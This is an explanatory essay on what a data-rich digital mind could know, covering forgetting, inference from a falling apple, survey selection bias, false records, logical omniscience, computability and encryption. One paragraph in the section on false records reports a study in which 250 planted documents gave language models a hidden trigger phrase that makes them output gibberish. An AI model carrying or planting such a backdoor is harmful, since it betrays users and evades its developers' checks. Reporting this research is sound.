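People forget most of what happens to them, and Richards and Frankland (2017) argue in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* that this is often useful. They estimate that a tenth of the brain's neurons could store about a billion separate memories, so lack of space can't be the main reason for forgetting. They propose that memory exists to guide decisions, and that forgetting helps with this in two ways.

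Forgetting removes outdated information. In one experiment, researchers trained mice to find a platform in a pool of water, then increased the growth of new neurons in some of them, which made those mice forget where the platform was. When the researchers moved it to the opposite side, the forgetful mice found it more efficiently than the others. A related experiment with smells showed that such mice were no better at learning things that didn't conflict with what they already knew, so forgetting hadn't simply made them better learners.

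Forgetting also helps a mind generalise, or apply what it has learned to new cases. A very flexible curve can pass through every point in a set of measurements and still predict the next one badly, because it has fitted the random noise in the data as well as the pattern. Statisticians call this overfitting. In Richards and Frankland's example, someone who remembers only that footballs are made of pentagons and hexagons is better prepared for a new one than someone who remembers the exact markings of every football they have seen. Engineers build something similar to forgetting into artificial neural networks through weight decay, which keeps shrinking a network's parameters during training and so pushes it towards simpler models of the data.

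The experiments on language models partly support this. The models that Morris and colleagues trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to generalise. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common.

However, memorising doesn't always prevent generalisation. The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes image-recognition networks that could memorise random labels but still generalised well when trained on real ones. Memorising can even help, because a network that stores the penguin as a special case doesn't have to distort its general idea of a bird to include it. Forgetting is therefore one way to generalise usefully, but a mind may not need it if it can learn the general pattern and also remember the exceptions.

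Studies of people with unusually good memories are sometimes taken as a warning about total recall. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described a man known as Patient S., who could forget things only by an effort of will and found it hard to generalise from one case to another. A few people have highly superior autobiographical memory, which lets them say what happened to them on almost any day since childhood and which day of the week it was. AJ, the first person identified with this ability, called her remembering "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting", according to the review *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*. Yet *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* notes that such people do no better than others at memorising material in a laboratory.

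In *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013) tested whether this ability protects people from false memories. They compared 20 people who had it with 38 of similar age and sex who did not. Earlier research had found that people with the ability correctly recall 97% of verifiable details.

- **Word lists.** Participants saw lists of related words, each built around a word that was missing, as "bed", "rest" and "dream" might be for "sleep". Both groups later claimed to recognise about 70% of the missing words.
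- **Misleading descriptions.** Participants looked at photographs of two crimes and then read descriptions containing six false details. Those with exceptional memories later accepted an average of 2.65 of the false details, compared with 1.92 for the others.
- **Film that doesn't exist.** Asked whether they had seen footage of United Airlines Flight 93 crashing on 11 September 2001, 20% of those with exceptional memories and 29% of the others said they had. No such footage exists, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

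Patihis and colleagues conclude that even people with exceptional memories reconstruct events when they recall them, and can mix in details from elsewhere. So a detailed and usually accurate memory can still produce convincing errors. This is weaker evidence about digital minds, because a computer that opens a file doesn't have to reconstruct it. A language model answering from its parameters is more like a person remembering, since it generates its answer afresh each time and may state as fact a date that never appeared in its training data.

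### An exact archive and a compressed model

A digital mind could avoid much of this trade-off by keeping an exact archive beside a compressed model. The model would learn general patterns, such as which symptoms tend to occur together, while the archive preserved every record unchanged. The archive can date each entry and mark it when it is out of date, so old entries need not mislead the mind as the platform's old position misled the mice. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives another reason for having both. Learning one task discards details that a very different task may later require, and an exact record keeps them available.

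The hospital mind would still have to select what to read. If it again has a thousand words on each of ten million patients and a window of 750,000 words, it can read the records of 750 patients at a time. If it picked those patients at random, it would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of the forty cancer patients who live along the river. It also couldn't check every possible group of forty patients, because there are about 10²³² such groups.

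A database program could find the cluster with little computation by counting cancers in each district, and the mind could run that count for every known disease. But this would find only patterns that show up by district. If the forty patients had instead received hip implants from the same faulty batch, the mind would have to group them by implant, and it would need a reason to try that grouping out of countless others.

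Summaries don't remove the difficulty. A short summary of each patient's record would let the mind read many more cases at once, but the summary might leave out the batch number of an implant that seemed unremarkable at the time. The number would still be in the archive, but a mind that had read only the summaries would have no particular reason to look it up.

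## How much does data by itself reveal about the world?

Some facts, such as the batch number of a faulty implant, are stored in an archive, where a digital mind will find them if it thinks to look. Most facts about the world aren't recorded directly in any archive, so a mind has to infer them from data that people collected for another purpose or never thought of as evidence.

### The falling apple

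The best-known optimistic view of how much can be inferred from data comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the story, the people of a cleverer Earth notice stars flickering at one bit per second. Within about a month and a half they receive some 4.2 million bits, which encode a picture. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and people use them to work out much of the physics of the universe that is simulating theirs. Yudkowsky then claims that a superintelligence attached to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He allows that it might still prefer Newton's older and simpler theory.

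One bit of relevant evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so k bits can separate at most 2ᵏ hypotheses. Twenty bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million. By comparison, an uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits.

The mind also needs to give each hypothesis some probability before it sees any data. Yudkowsky appeals to an ideal called Solomonoff induction, which covers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. Roughly, a program of L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The known laws of physics are short. One reader who joined the debate guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. A hypothesis of that length starts with a tiny weight, but about 8,000 bits of evidence in its favour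 would offset that, and one frame contains more than 900 times as many bits.

Nobody could carry out Solomonoff induction, because it requires infinite computing power. Yudkowsky uses it only to show how high the theoretical limit is, and he would bet that even a superintelligence won't come close to that limit. He adds that, when counting bits of information, a repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

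In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues, in effect, that the apple meets neither condition. titotal accepts that the first few frames would teach a mind a great deal, perhaps including that the world contains solid three-dimensional objects and that things can accelerate. But the gains from more data shrink quickly. Frame 2,001 of a video adds almost nothing to the first 2,000, and a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is hardly more informative than one from a toy camera.

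The video also contains very little information about gravity. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move slightly more than a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that because the post treats the force as the acceleration, but even the corrected distance is too small for a webcam to detect.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

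A mind that saw only the apple falling could explain the fall more simply than Newton did. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull equally on everything. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture with about 10²⁵ times the mass of anything in it.

General relativity is much harder to infer. Near the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's theory are of the order of GM/(rc²), or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. A webcam might locate an apple to one part in a thousand, which is more than a million times too coarse. Averaging over n frames reduces random errors by a factor of √n, so the mind would need about two trillion frames, or two thousand years of video at 30 frames a second. Averaging would not remove errors caused by draughts or flaws in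 the lens. Even perfect footage of a falling apple would not be enough to identify the correction, because a very slightly heavier Earth would have the same effect, and the mind doesn't know how heavy the Earth is.

### Thinking of a theory and having evidence for it

Several readers of titotal's post defended Yudkowsky. One pointed out that the frames don't favour Newton over Einstein either. General relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind familiar with the mathematics of curved spaces, and if so, it should remain a candidate. titotal replied that general relativity becomes the natural choice only for someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, as Einstein did.

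Other readers thought the light on the apple would be more useful than its fall, since its spectrum contains information about atoms. But a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, which is too few to reconstruct a spectrum. Another reader noted that the laws of physics are only a small part of what the mind must infer. It also has to work out that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, and how they produce the pixels, which takes many more bits than the laws do.

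One reader argued that the mind could rule out most conceivable laws of physics because they would never produce apples, or people to film them. titotal had designed the post to counter this kind of argument. In it, titotal shows pictures of an apple and some grass and asks readers how a mind could get from them to relativity, but both pictures are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

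The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Yudkowsky wrote only that relativity would be under consideration. In Bayesian reasoning, you update the odds between two theories by multiplying them by how much more probable one theory made the observation than the other did. Suppose the mind starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of Newton. Both theories predict the same pixels, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 however many frames the mind sees. Relativity is under consideration, but it already was before the first frame. Yudkowsky's claim may therefore be true of an ideal reasoner, but it gives no reason to think that such a reasoner could learn from the frames which theory is right.

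Physicists moved from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's because of observations on which the two theories disagree. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) describes two. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory can explain, and Einstein's theory gives this number without any adjustment. Einstein's theory also predicts that starlight passing near the Sun bends twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggests, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919. titotal agrees that an AI with such observations could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did.

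Physicists now have the opposite problem with quantum gravity: several theories and no experiment that picks one. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran added another in an 83-page paper written with extensive help from the language model GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the work took about 400 million tokens and that the theory yields Einstein's equations at low energies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which develops the model and provided the computing power, praised the perseverance behind the work. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had caused, and Peter Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt". Any candidate theory must agree with known physics, but as Science 2.0 points out, a theory that fits the existing data still has to be tested against data that nobody has collected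 yet.

### Models that have never read the answer

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has suggested a fairer test than the apple. A model would be trained only on text from before 1911, then tested on whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. It would have the observations and ideas that Einstein had, but not the answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions one attempt, called Machina Mirabilis. The paper adds that if AI systems could rediscover old theories but not find comparable new ones, the obstacle might be that the remaining theories are very complicated or impossible to test.

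Modern models can't show how much data reveals by itself, because their training data includes accounts of past discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence. The episodes included Einstein's break with the older ether theory and the discovery of dark energy. With the episodes named, the model was right 87% of the time. With the names disguised, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. It still recognised relativity every time, because the formula is distinctive whatever letters it uses.

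Two groups have therefore trained models on old text alone. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model whose training text ends in 1930. They showed it a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. When given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, the model wrote the decoding function, which required changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model with an earlier cutoff.

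These models are too weak to provide much evidence about whether a capable mind could find relativity in the records of 1911. Luo and colleagues gave several of them a multiple-choice test of easy school science. Their own model scored 43% and talkie 56%, while a modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 77%. A success would also be hard to trust, because later facts get into old collections through editors' introductions and wrongly dated documents. For example, talkie has information about the United Nations, which was founded fifteen years after its training text is supposed to end.

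*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether language models about the size of GPT-2, an early, small model, could work out the concept of zero from arithmetic that didn't include it. None could, but they improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero. Models that had first learned language needed about half as many examples.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model to predict the positions of planets. Its predictions were accurate, but it had not learned Newton's laws. When the researchers examined what it had learned about gravity, they found a different law for each subset of the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data. In the seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler could likewise describe the planets'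 orbits precisely but could not explain their shape, and his rules did not apply to anything else. Newton's laws explained the orbits and also applied to falling apples. It is possible to predict the planets' motion very well with a wrong idea, or no idea, of what causes it, and more data of the same kind may never expose the error.

The strongest AI agents partly show the same pattern. *EurekaBench* (2026) gave seven of them 26 long research tasks in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics, and checked their explanations against 306 insights that a correct account should support. The agents predicted the data better than human scientists did but found far fewer of the insights, and they tended to fixate on predictive accuracy.

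Poor calculation skills don't explain this. According to iXBT's *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world-class expert most of a day. The physicists marked several of its answers wrong, then later found the mistakes in their own solutions. But those problems required known methods, and deducing an answer from accepted laws is a different task from finding the laws.

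A mind can run experiments to get the data it needs instead of waiting for that data to turn up. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes an experiment at Yale University in which the model Claude controls the shape of laser pulses fired at rubidium atoms and collects the results. It can produce in one night what would take people a week. A superintelligence that wanted to know about gravity would presumably also run experiments rather than just watch apples fall.

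### Who gets into the data

One apple is much more representative of other apples than one person is of other people. Data about people can also mislead because whether someone appears in a dataset often depends on what is being studied. Hospital records, for example, contain more sick people than healthy ones.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the resulting error. Suppose a dataset covers a fraction f of a population, and someone uses the average of the recorded people as an estimate for everybody. Then

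error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, a measure of how much people differ, and ρ is the correlation between being recorded and having a high value. If being recorded is unrelated to the value, ρ is zero and so is the error.

1. Let R be 1 for each person in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. The average of R over the population is f.
2. Let G be the quantity of interest. The average of G among recorded people equals the population average of R × G, divided by f.
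3. Subtract the true average of G. What remains is the covariance of R and G, divided by f.
4. The covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and G. For R, which is always 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)).
5. Dividing by f turns √(f(1 − f)) into √((1 − f)/f), which gives the formula.

The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any dataset whose recorded values are correct. Random sampling works because it makes ρ tiny. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred.

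In a large population, even a small ρ can make a survey far less accurate than its size suggests. Meng estimated from a survey on the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between responding and saying one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. Suppose that 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, answered a survey with this correlation. With f = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the error would be about 2.5 percentage points, while the usual margin of error for a sample of that size is less than a tenth of a point. A random sample of about 400 people would be just as accurate. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

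The hospital mind could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it has records on ten million people in a country of 12.5 million, and 30% of the population has some chronic illness. If 95% of ill people have a record but only about 74% of the others do, the mind will find chronic illness in 35.6% of its records. That error of 5.6 points is about the typical error of a random sample of 66 people.

*Are We There Yet?* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

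| Survey | Responses in each round | Overestimate by May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 | 5 points |

The largest vaccination survey, Delphi-Facebook, was the least accurate. It put the share of vaccinated people at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). By Meng's formula, a correlation of only about 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey would produce an error of 17 points, and a random sample of nine people would typically be as accurate.

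The same thing happened in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares a survey with a median sample of 25,000 with one of 2,700. The larger survey's errors averaged 37%, compared with 14% for the smaller one.

Statisticians can correct for some of this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. If young people rarely answer, each one who does can count for more. But this fails if those who answer differ from others of the same age and region, and the estimates from India were wrong by that much even after weighting. A mind can't find the correlation by studying the dataset more closely, because the correlation depends on people who aren't in the dataset. Bradley and colleagues could measure the errors only because the CDC had a separate count.

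A digital mind could avoid this error by recording nearly everybody, since the error shrinks to zero as f approaches 1. Where it can't record that many people, a small random sample may be more useful than another few million records. Meng recommends giving small but high-quality sources much more weight than their size alone would justify, and a mind that understood this could commission such a source.

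### False, planted and machine-written records

Meng's formula assumes that every recorded value is true, but digital archives contain many false ones. Some errors come from copying. All the text that Levine and colleagues used had to be transcribed from paper, and conventional scanning software garbled much of it. For the same amount of computing, models trained on its output achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts into old books. These insertions may well be worse for a mind that relies on the archive, because they are harder to notice than scrambled letters.

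Other false records are deliberate. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that adding as few as 250 harmful documents to a language model's training text could make it produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number needed hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, so training the largest on about twenty times as much text as the smallest didn't protect it. The researchers deliberately chose a harmless effect, and the experiment doesn't show that a planted falsehood about, say, a drug would spread as easily.

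People may also falsify data to protect themselves. Helbing (2013), in *Google as God?*, expected companies to sell fake identities and fake records of movement to people who wanted to hide their real ones. People have more reason to buy these fakes when a digital mind relies more on data about identity and movement.

Language models now write a growing share of text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare cases disappeared first, and eventually the output bore little resemblance to the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models avoided this when they trained on the original text together with the generated text. An exact archive of original records would therefore give a digital mind some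 protection, provided the mind could still tell which records were original.

The origin of records matters because copies can look like independent confirmation. Suppose medical records are right nine times out of ten about whether a patient reacts to a drug, both for patients who do and for patients who don't. If three independent records say that a patient reacts to the drug, they multiply the odds that it's true by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. If two of them are summaries that an AI wrote from the first, the odds should be multiplied only by 9. If the first was also forged, the odds shouldn't rise at all. The three files could contain exactly the same bits in each case.

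### What nobody records

Even a complete and accurate archive would leave out much of what people know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of cargo steamers and an estate agent who knows of short-lived opportunities. No single person has all this knowledge, and Hayek thought a central planner could not get it from statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place, quality or other details that may matter for the decision.

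Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the people on the spot and have them learn from prices what they need to know about everyone else. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and said that we can know more than we can tell. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before any measurement changes, and be unable to explain how. A digital mind that had only the hospital's measurements would not yet detect the decline.

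In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig reply that AI could change this, because it can turn local and tacit knowledge into data that others can store and transfer, and can process far more information in one place than a human planner could. Economists often say that local people control local assets because their knowledge can't be separated from the people who hold it. If a machine can capture that knowledge, this reason weakens, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect ownership and decisions to become more centralised.

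Hayek's argument does seem to depend partly on the technology of his time. Sensors can immediately report that a ship's hold is empty. A model can learn a skill from examples without anyone putting it into words, as image-recognition programs do. Given enough video of patients who got worse and patients who didn't, the hospital mind might learn to recognize the signs the nurse notices, though only on wards with cameras.

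A shipper whose income depends on knowing about empty holds has no reason to share that knowledge with a rival or a rival's machine. Helbing doubts that central control would work even with very good data, and thinks flexible adaptation to local needs works better for complex systems that keep changing. He also argues that people need privacy to form their own opinions. If so, recording people all the time would affect the opinions they form, and therefore the data.

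Some of the facts a planner needs don't exist yet. A patient may not know whether she would accept a risky operation until a surgeon offers it and she has talked it over with her family. Until then, the hospital mind can only use similar patients' choices to estimate the probability that she will accept.

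## Would a digital mind know everything that follows from its data?

A mind can often learn something new without new data by working out what its existing records imply. For example, the addresses and diagnoses of the forty cancer patients along the river already determine that there is a cluster, even if no one has noticed it. A digital mind could draw far more of these conclusions than a person could, but greater speed wouldn't remove every limit.

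### Logical omniscience

In the 1960s the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed a logic of knowledge that philosophers and computer scientists still use. In this logic, someone knows a proposition if it is true in every possible world they haven't ruled out. A nurse who knows that a patient is in ward 3 or ward 4, and then learns that ward 4 is closed, knows that the patient is in ward 3, because that is true in every world the nurse hasn't ruled out.

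This model implies that people know more than they do. Suppose the hospital mind knows every entry in its records. Every possible world with those entries also contains the cluster, so the cluster exists in every world the mind hasn't ruled out. By Hintikka's definition, the mind knows about the cluster before it has compared any patients. It also knows every theorem of mathematics, because theorems are true in all possible worlds. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience.

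No real reasoner is like this. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) points out that someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker observed that a logically omniscient thinker would never need to think about facts it already knew, though philosophers spend most of their time doing this. We could instead define someone's knowledge as a list of sentences that needn't include all their consequences, but that wouldn't explain why some sentences are on the list and others aren't.

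### Knowing how to find the answer

Stalnaker asks whether you know the prime factors of 1,591. Most people can't say, but if asked whether 43 × 37 is 1,591, they can soon confirm it. The two questions have the same answer, so it is hard to say whether they know it.

Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Someone who knows Spanish, for example, can understand countless sentences they have never heard. Most people have a good method for multiplying but not for factoring, which is why they can work out that 37 × 43 is 1,591 but can't easily find the factors of 1,591.

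Computer scientists make "reasonable time" precise by looking at how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. They usually count a method as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, counts as inefficient. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second could compare every pair among ten million patients in less than a thousandth of a second, because there are about n²/2 pairs. Checking every group that can be formed from 60 patients would take it about a second. With 80 patients it would take two weeks, and with 100 patients about 40,000 years.

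This approach avoids logical omniscience. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some simple operations, including addition and multiplication, and some rules for combining them. The functions that follow from his rules are exactly those that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. A mind could therefore know how to calculate everything that follows from Cobham's list without knowing how to calculate every function.

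Aaronson discusses several objections. One is that the same question can belong to both an easy family of questions and a hard one. People usually struggle to tell whether a large number is prime, but they can easily see that 432,150 isn't, because it ends in 0. Another is that the theory describes how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, while an ordinary chessboard has a fixed size. Perfect play might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, but the theory doesn't class any fixed number of steps as infeasible. Aaronson accepts that nobody has yet found a satisfactory formal account of knowledge. His proposal still seems a good test for a digital mind, because it depends on what the mind can work out by the time someone needs the answer.

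A mind can also estimate the probability of a consequence it hasn't derived. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) treats such estimates as prices in a betting market and proposes a standard for them. Roughly, no gambler using a polynomial-time strategy should be able to make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only limited losses.

### Questions that no program can always answer

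Some families of questions have no general method for answering them, however much time is available. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to the following proof.

1. Suppose that a program H always answers this question correctly.
2. Use H to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program p, it runs H to find out whether p would stop if p received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, D stops.
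3. Now give D its own text. If D stops, then H must have answered yes, so D loops forever. If D runs forever, then H must have answered no, so D stops.
4. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

The reasoning resembles Cantor's proof that a set has more subsets than members. Since a digital mind is a program, it can't be H, however intelligent it is. It could still be right about a great many programs, but it can't have a method that works for all of them.

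The proof also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A program with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. A larger computer could therefore find out whether the program stops by running it and counting its steps. But even for a program with 1,000 bits of memory, this could take about 10³⁰¹ steps.

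In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a more general result. No program can always tell whether another program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If the hospital mind had a tool that could examine any program and determine whether it will ever order a fatal dose, it could use the tool to solve the halting problem. It would take any program p that can't place orders and add a final instruction to order a fatal dose. The new program would order the dose exactly when p stops, so the tool would determine whether p stops. Despite Rice's theorem, engineers can sometimes prove that a particular program is safe, especially if they wrote it with this in mind.

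Kurt Gödel had already found a limit on proof in 1931. His first incompleteness theorem states that any set of axioms that a program could list, that is free of contradictions and that covers basic arithmetic will leave some statement about whole numbers neither provable nor disprovable. His second theorem states that the consistency of such a set can't be proved from its own axioms. A version of the first theorem follows from the fact that no program can solve the halting problem. If a program could list a set of true axioms that settled whether each program stops, a computer could solve the halting problem by searching all possible proofs for the one about a given program. Mathematicians can add new axioms, but a larger set that meets the same conditions will leave other statements unsettled.

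The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can do something here that no computer can, because they can see that their own rules are consistent. Aaronson finds this unconvincing. Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency, as Gottlob Frege was about his own system, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to a computer that may make mistakes as people do. So there is little reason to think these limits apply only to digital minds.

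Few questions about hospital records are of this kind. The records are finite, so the mind could find any pattern in them by a search that is certain to end, but the search might take far too long.

### Answers that take too long to compute

Gödel described this problem in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. A computer can find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every possible string of up to n symbols. If each symbol is a single bit and n is 1,000, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings to try. Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a computer had checked them all. Gödel wondered whether there was a much faster way.

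His question is now known as P versus NP. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. For example, it is easy to check a completed sudoku, but it can be hard to complete one. Similarly, a hospital manager can quickly check that a rota gives every ward enough nurses and respects everyone's leave, but may struggle to produce such a rota. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, where "easy" means possible in polynomial time.

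A problem in NP is "NP-complete" if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Examples include solving large sudokus, planning the shortest route through many cities, and Gödel's problem of finding proofs of limited length. If a fast method for any of these existed, a digital mind could use it to find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. This would bring it much closer to logical omniscience, at least in mathematics.

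Nearly all experts assume that P ≠ NP. According to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), the question was still open in late November 2026. The article also notes that a proof that P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to be useful. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but our imaginary machine would need far longer than the age of the universe to run it when n = 10.

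### Data that a mind can hold but not read

Encryption is designed to make some consequences hard to find. It relies on one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse for almost all inputs. Multiplying two large prime numbers appears to be one. The widely used RSA encryption system is secure only if nobody can recover the two primes from their product.

Suppose the hospital mind has an encrypted backup from a small clinic but doesn't have the key, which is 256 bits long.

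- There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷.
- A machine that tests 10¹⁸ keys a second would take 1.16 × 10⁵⁹ seconds to try them all.
- A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 3.7 × 10⁵¹ years.
- On average the machine would find the key halfway through, after about 1.8 × 10⁵¹ years. That is more than 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe.

A billion such machines would still need about 10⁴² years. A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm, which reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root, 2¹²⁸. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, that would take about eleven trillion years.

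The mind already has the clinic's records in the sense that the encrypted backup determines what they contain. By a rule that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1949, once an encrypted English text is longer than about 80 letters, only one 256-bit key is likely to turn it into something readable. A logically omniscient mind could therefore read the records immediately. But if the clinic had used a random key as long as the backup, and used it only once, every text of the same length would have a key that produces it from the backup. Even a logically omniscient mind couldn't tell which text was the right one.

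In practice, a digital mind would look for a way to avoid trying every key, such as a stolen password or a flaw in the encryption method. Nobody has proved that the standard methods have no such flaw. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) mentions that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model developed an attack on a simplified version of AES, a standard that often uses 256-bit keys.

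In November, Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" AI companies had unpublished results that would break some encryption now in use. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos que afectarían* (2026) reports that he didn't know what the results were and later said they fell far short of the fast factoring method others had rumoured. No one had publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a digital mind to break some codes that people now trust, but there is no good evidence that it could break them all.

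### What AI proved in 2026

Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's proof shows that, in these equations, a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a stronger result that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced on 20 November. It shows that the speed can become infinite without any outside force.

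On the same day, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which are closely related to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists certified it the next day, after running several independent checking programs. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026).

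Finding a proof took 167 years, and checking one took about a day. P versus NP is the question of whether gaps like this are unavoidable, which a single example can't settle.

Some of the year's proofs had apparently been within reach for a while. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, as saying that the proof used many ideas people had "toyed with" but never put together.

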